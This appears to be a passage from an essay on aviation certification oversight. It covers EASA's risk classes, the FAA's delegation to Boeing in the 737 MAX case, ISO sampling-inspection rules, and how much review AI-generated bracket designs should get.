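The guidance, published in the UK as the CAA's *AMC 21.B.100(a)*, treats evidence as novel if the technology, the requirement or the method of showing compliance is new to the industry, the manufacturer or the authority's own experts. Printing metal parts is novel for a company doing it for the first time, even if its competitors have done it for years. Replacing a test with a simulation can also be novel. Evidence is complex if, for example, an analysis is sensitive to its assumptions or a test result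 needs a lot of interpretation. It is critical if, among other things, a breach of the requirement could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure.

The authority rates the company's performance from audits, earlier projects and the opening phase of the current one, and shares the ratings with the company. A new company's performance is unknown, which the authority treats the same as low. EASA (2024) combines the four factors in one table of risk classes.

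| Possible harm | Evidence | High performance | Medium performance | Low or unknown performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not critical | Neither novel nor complex | Class 1 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| Not critical | Novel or complex | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| Not critical | Both | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 3 |
| Critical | Neither novel nor complex | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| Critical | Novel or complex | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
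| Critical | Both | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 4 |

In class 1, the authority verifies none of the evidence. In class 2, it typically reviews a small portion and may watch a few tests. In class 3, it reviews a large amount and attends some tests. In class 4, it also interprets test results in detail and attends many tests.

Static strength is critical for both brackets in the earlier example, the flat one that the manufacturer thickened and the one with three branches, because EASA's guidance for structures treats parts whose failure could injure occupants as critical. The flat bracket is otherwise routine. If the manufacturer makes the branching bracket by metal printing, which it has not used before, that would count as novel, because EASA gives additive manufacturing as an example of novelty. EASA also counts evidence as complex if engineers have difficulty modelling how a structure's supports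 hold it, particularly when it has more supports than it needs, so the branching bracket's three bolts may well make it complex.

Compared with a low company rating, a high one moves the flat bracket from class 3 to class 1 and the branching bracket from class 4 to class 3. A good record therefore removes the authority's check of the familiar flat bracket but only reduces its check of the unfamiliar branching one.

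The guidance also lists a change in software tools as a possible source of novelty. That passage concerns how the manufacturer shows compliance, so it would apply if the manufacturer submits the generator's predicted failure loads as evidence. It applies less clearly if the generator only draws the shape. If it does apply, the flat bracket moves from class 1 to class 2 even for the best-rated company, and each update to the generator could do the same.

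Even in class 1, the company's own compliance verification engineers examine the evidence, and the authority may ask to see any of it. The authority also takes part in some work regardless of class. For example, it is involved when a manufacturer uses flight or simulator tests to classify failures that affect an aircraft's handling.

A good record can allow a design company to certify some changes without a decision from the authority. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019), an approved company may do this for certain major changes if it has already performed satisfactorily on similar changes with EASA involved and the new changes are of limited novelty. EASA grants this privilege to the company rather than to a design method.

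### The FAA's choices and a Senate bill

The FAA also aims to keep the riskier findings for its own engineers and delegate others. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, could not see how the FAA chose what its staff overseeing Boeing would examine. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) notes that other authorities had published guidelines for this choice, typically based on criticality, novelty or past experience. It recommends that the FAA consider objective criteria of its own.

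Congress is now considering delegation for manufacturers with much shorter records. The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, which six senators introduced in February 2026, would require the FAA to issue guidance on delegation for electric air taxis and similar new aircraft. The FAA would also have to publish expected timelines and plan improvements to its issue papers, in which it and an applicant work out questions the rules leave open. According to Mondaq, a Senate committee passed an amended version on 22 July with three votes against, while the House version was still awaiting committee action. At a hearing in December 2025, the chair of the House aviation subcommittee said nobody yet had a type certificate for such an aircraft. Under the European table, many of these companies would start with an unknown performance rating.

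### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, 45 years after the first 737 was certified, so it had about as much relevant experience as a manufacturer can have. The new engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing therefore added a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down. A high reading from only one of the two sensors that measure this angle could activate MCAS.

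On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down again after the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing had classified unwanted activation of MCAS as major, two classes below catastrophic. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, explains that this classification depended on pilots recognising the stabiliser's movement and countering it promptly. Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but the test moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts about airspeed and altitude.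 The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

JATR examined the timing. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing expected pilots to overcome without difficulty. On the accident flights, the first automatic movement lasted nine or ten seconds, or about 2.5 degrees at that rate. JATR found no studies that supported the guidance. The three-second figure dated from a time when crews constantly monitored the autopilot, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times even for events they expected.

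Boeing's experience may have contributed to the mistake. An earlier form of MCAS was already in use on a tanker based on the 767. According to JATR, Boeing reused data, architecture and assumptions from a previous aircraft without examining closely enough whether they suited the new one. Boeing also extended MCAS from high-speed manoeuvres to low speeds, and did not update some of the certification documents to describe the change. Success in the old conditions was weak evidence about the new ones, as it is when engineers use a model outside its validity domain.

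The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing's ODA unit, and later delegated more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. JATR also reported signs of undue pressure on members of the unit. Company procedures required them to try to resolve difficulties internally before involving the FAA's experts.

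JATR believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. One reason to doubt this is that the four-second assumption followed the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer might have accepted it as readily as a Boeing employee. But JATR expected the FAA to find the problem another way. MCAS used the stabiliser to change how the control column felt to the pilot, a use the regulations did not cover. If FAA specialists had understood this, they would probably have required an issue paper, and the analysis for it would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface with which pilots normally raise and lower the nose.

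Under the European table, a design's class can depend heavily on how the manufacturer describes it. EASA lists automatic trim functions as complex and changes to an aircraft's handling as critical. With a high performance rating, MCAS would fall in class 3 if Boeing described it as novel, but in class 2 if Boeing described it as an existing function. This classification is hypothetical because EASA first issued the memorandum in July 2019, after both accidents. JATR thought MCAS should have counted as novel because it differed so much from the tanker's version.

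### The case for delegation

JATR concluded that, with adequate FAA engagement and oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise ...", and it didn't recommend ending the practice. Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work, which gives them access to expertise their own staff lack. JATR found that some FAA engineers on the 737 MAX had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft. Transferring every finding to 24 FAA engineers would also have left them little time for the important ones.

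The long-term safety record also supports the system. In his covering letter, JATR's chair, Christopher Hart, cited a five-year average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. In the United States, one airline passenger had died in an accident in more than ten years. Extensive delegation is therefore compatible with very safe flying, but these figures can't show how much it contributed, because they reflect pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control as well as certification.

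### Boeing's authority since the accidents

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 bans interference with ODA unit members, which addresses the pressure that JATR reported. It also requires validation of assumptions about human behaviour, which addresses the mistake about pilots' reactions. However, the validation rule covers only failures that could be catastrophic or hazardous, so it depends on somebody recognising the danger. Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, a less severe category.

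Boeing also lost a different kind of delegated authority, the right to issue airworthiness certificates, which each cover one newly built aircraft rather than the type design (Airways). The FAA withdrew this right for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after quality problems in production. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that its findings about production quality over eight months were comparable to Boeing's, and let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. It had already renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025.

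The alternating weeks gave the FAA an outside measurement of the same production line over the same months, which a manufacturer's own record lacks. A similar trial could compare a company's reviews of AI-generated brackets with an authority's. But production inspectors see many aircraft built to the same design, and their results are little help in finding a mistaken assumption in the design itself.

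### Relaxed and tightened inspection

Factories have formal rules for relaxing and restoring inspection. A buyer who receives regular batches of bolts can test a sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch on the result. The usual international standard, ISO 2859-1 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adjusts the inspection to the producer's recent results. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces the standard's origins to an American military standard. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out the main conditions for changing the level of inspection, as they stood before the 2026 revision.

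| Change in inspection | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | A score that builds up with good batches reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails |
| Normal to tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Tightened to discontinued | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

A producer needs a run of good batches to earn reduced inspection but loses it after one bad batch. Ten accepted batches can replace the score normally used to decide this if the responsible authority approves (ISO, 2011). The third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), adds a further step in which inspectors skip randomly chosen batches if the producer and product qualify.

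The standard applies to a continuing series of batches that one producer makes using one process. Inspectors must apply the rules separately to each process. An AI generator's output resembles such a series only while the generator's version stays the same.

### When one design in ten gets a review

Suppose a full review always finds a serious defect, and outside reviewers find none after fully reviewing 299 designs from one generator version. This shows with 95% confidence that the version's serious defect rate is below 1%. The authority then lets them review only one design in ten, chosen at random. Later, the supplier updates the generator, and 5% of the new designs have a serious defect.

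The chance that a new design is both defective and under review is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so reviewers catch their first defective design after an average of 1 / 0.005 = 200 designs. About ten of those 200 are defective, and nine of them pass without review.

| Share of designs reviewed | Average number of designs up to the first catch | Average number of defective designs missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 0 |
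| One in two | 40 | 1 |
| One in five | 100 | 4 |
| One in ten | 200 | 9 |
| One in twenty | 400 | 19 |

The last column doesn't depend on the defect rate. If reviewers catch one in ten defective designs, they miss an average of nine before the first catch, whether the defect rate is 5% or 1%. A lower rate only spreads those nine over more designs. At a 5% defect rate, there is also about a 10% chance that reviewers catch nothing in the first 460 designs, by which time they would have passed about 21 defective ones.

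Missing a defective design can do more damage than missing a defective bolt, because the manufacturer makes many parts from each design. If each bracket design goes into hundreds of seats, nine defective designs mean thousands of defective brackets. After catching the first defective design, reviewers could go back to the roughly 180 designs they had skipped and find the other nine, but some of the brackets might already be in service.

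The authority could follow ISO's principle by treating each generator version as a new process and returning to full review after every update. At a 5% defect rate, the reviewers would then find the first defect after about 20 designs and miss none. But if the supplier updated the generator after every 250 designs, the manufacturer would never complete the 299 reviews needed to qualify for a lighter check.

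A compromise would be to review the first 59 designs after each update. If 5% of designs are defective, this gives a 95% chance of finding at least one defective design, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If 1% are defective, the chance is only about 45%. The authority would have to decide how large an increase in the defect rate it is willing to risk missing.

### Who answers for an AI-generated design

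A company that earns lighter review can still lose that privilege. Boeing went more than six years without full authority to certify its new 737 MAX aircraft. A regulator can refuse to accept a generator's designs, but any penalty falls on the companies that sell or use the generator. Similarly, a passenger injured by a broken bracket can sue a company but not the generator. The manufacturer and the AI supplier may then disagree about which of them should pay, especially if their contract limits the supplier's liability, and a good prediction record doesn't settle that dispute.

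A company also has staff who can answer a reviewer's questions. In the wind foundation case, people answered three rounds of questions and revised the design. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but reviewers can't assume that it describes how the model arrived at the shape. Experience also depends on people, so under the European guidance, the authority may treat a company's evidence as novel if the company fails to pass on know-how internally, however many similar projects it has completed.

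Companies usually change gradually, while a supplier can replace a generator's underlying model in a day. But between updates, the generator may be more stable than a company. Engineers can rerun a fixed version on the same thousand problems and compare the answers, which they can't do with a design department whose members leave, get tired or face deadline pressure. A record from one fixed version could therefore be better evidence than a company's reputation, though only for the narrow quantity it measures.

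The existing rules suggest giving the credit to the company that uses the generator. When the authority rates a design organisation, it may consider how well the organisation oversees its subcontractors and suppliers. A manufacturer may propose a supplier's rating in place of its own only if it fully delegates the compliance work to that supplier and the supplier holds a design organisation approval, which a generator can't hold. But a manufacturer could improve its own rating by testing each version, restricting the generator to suitable brackets and reporting failures promptly, and could lose that rating by handling an update carelessly.
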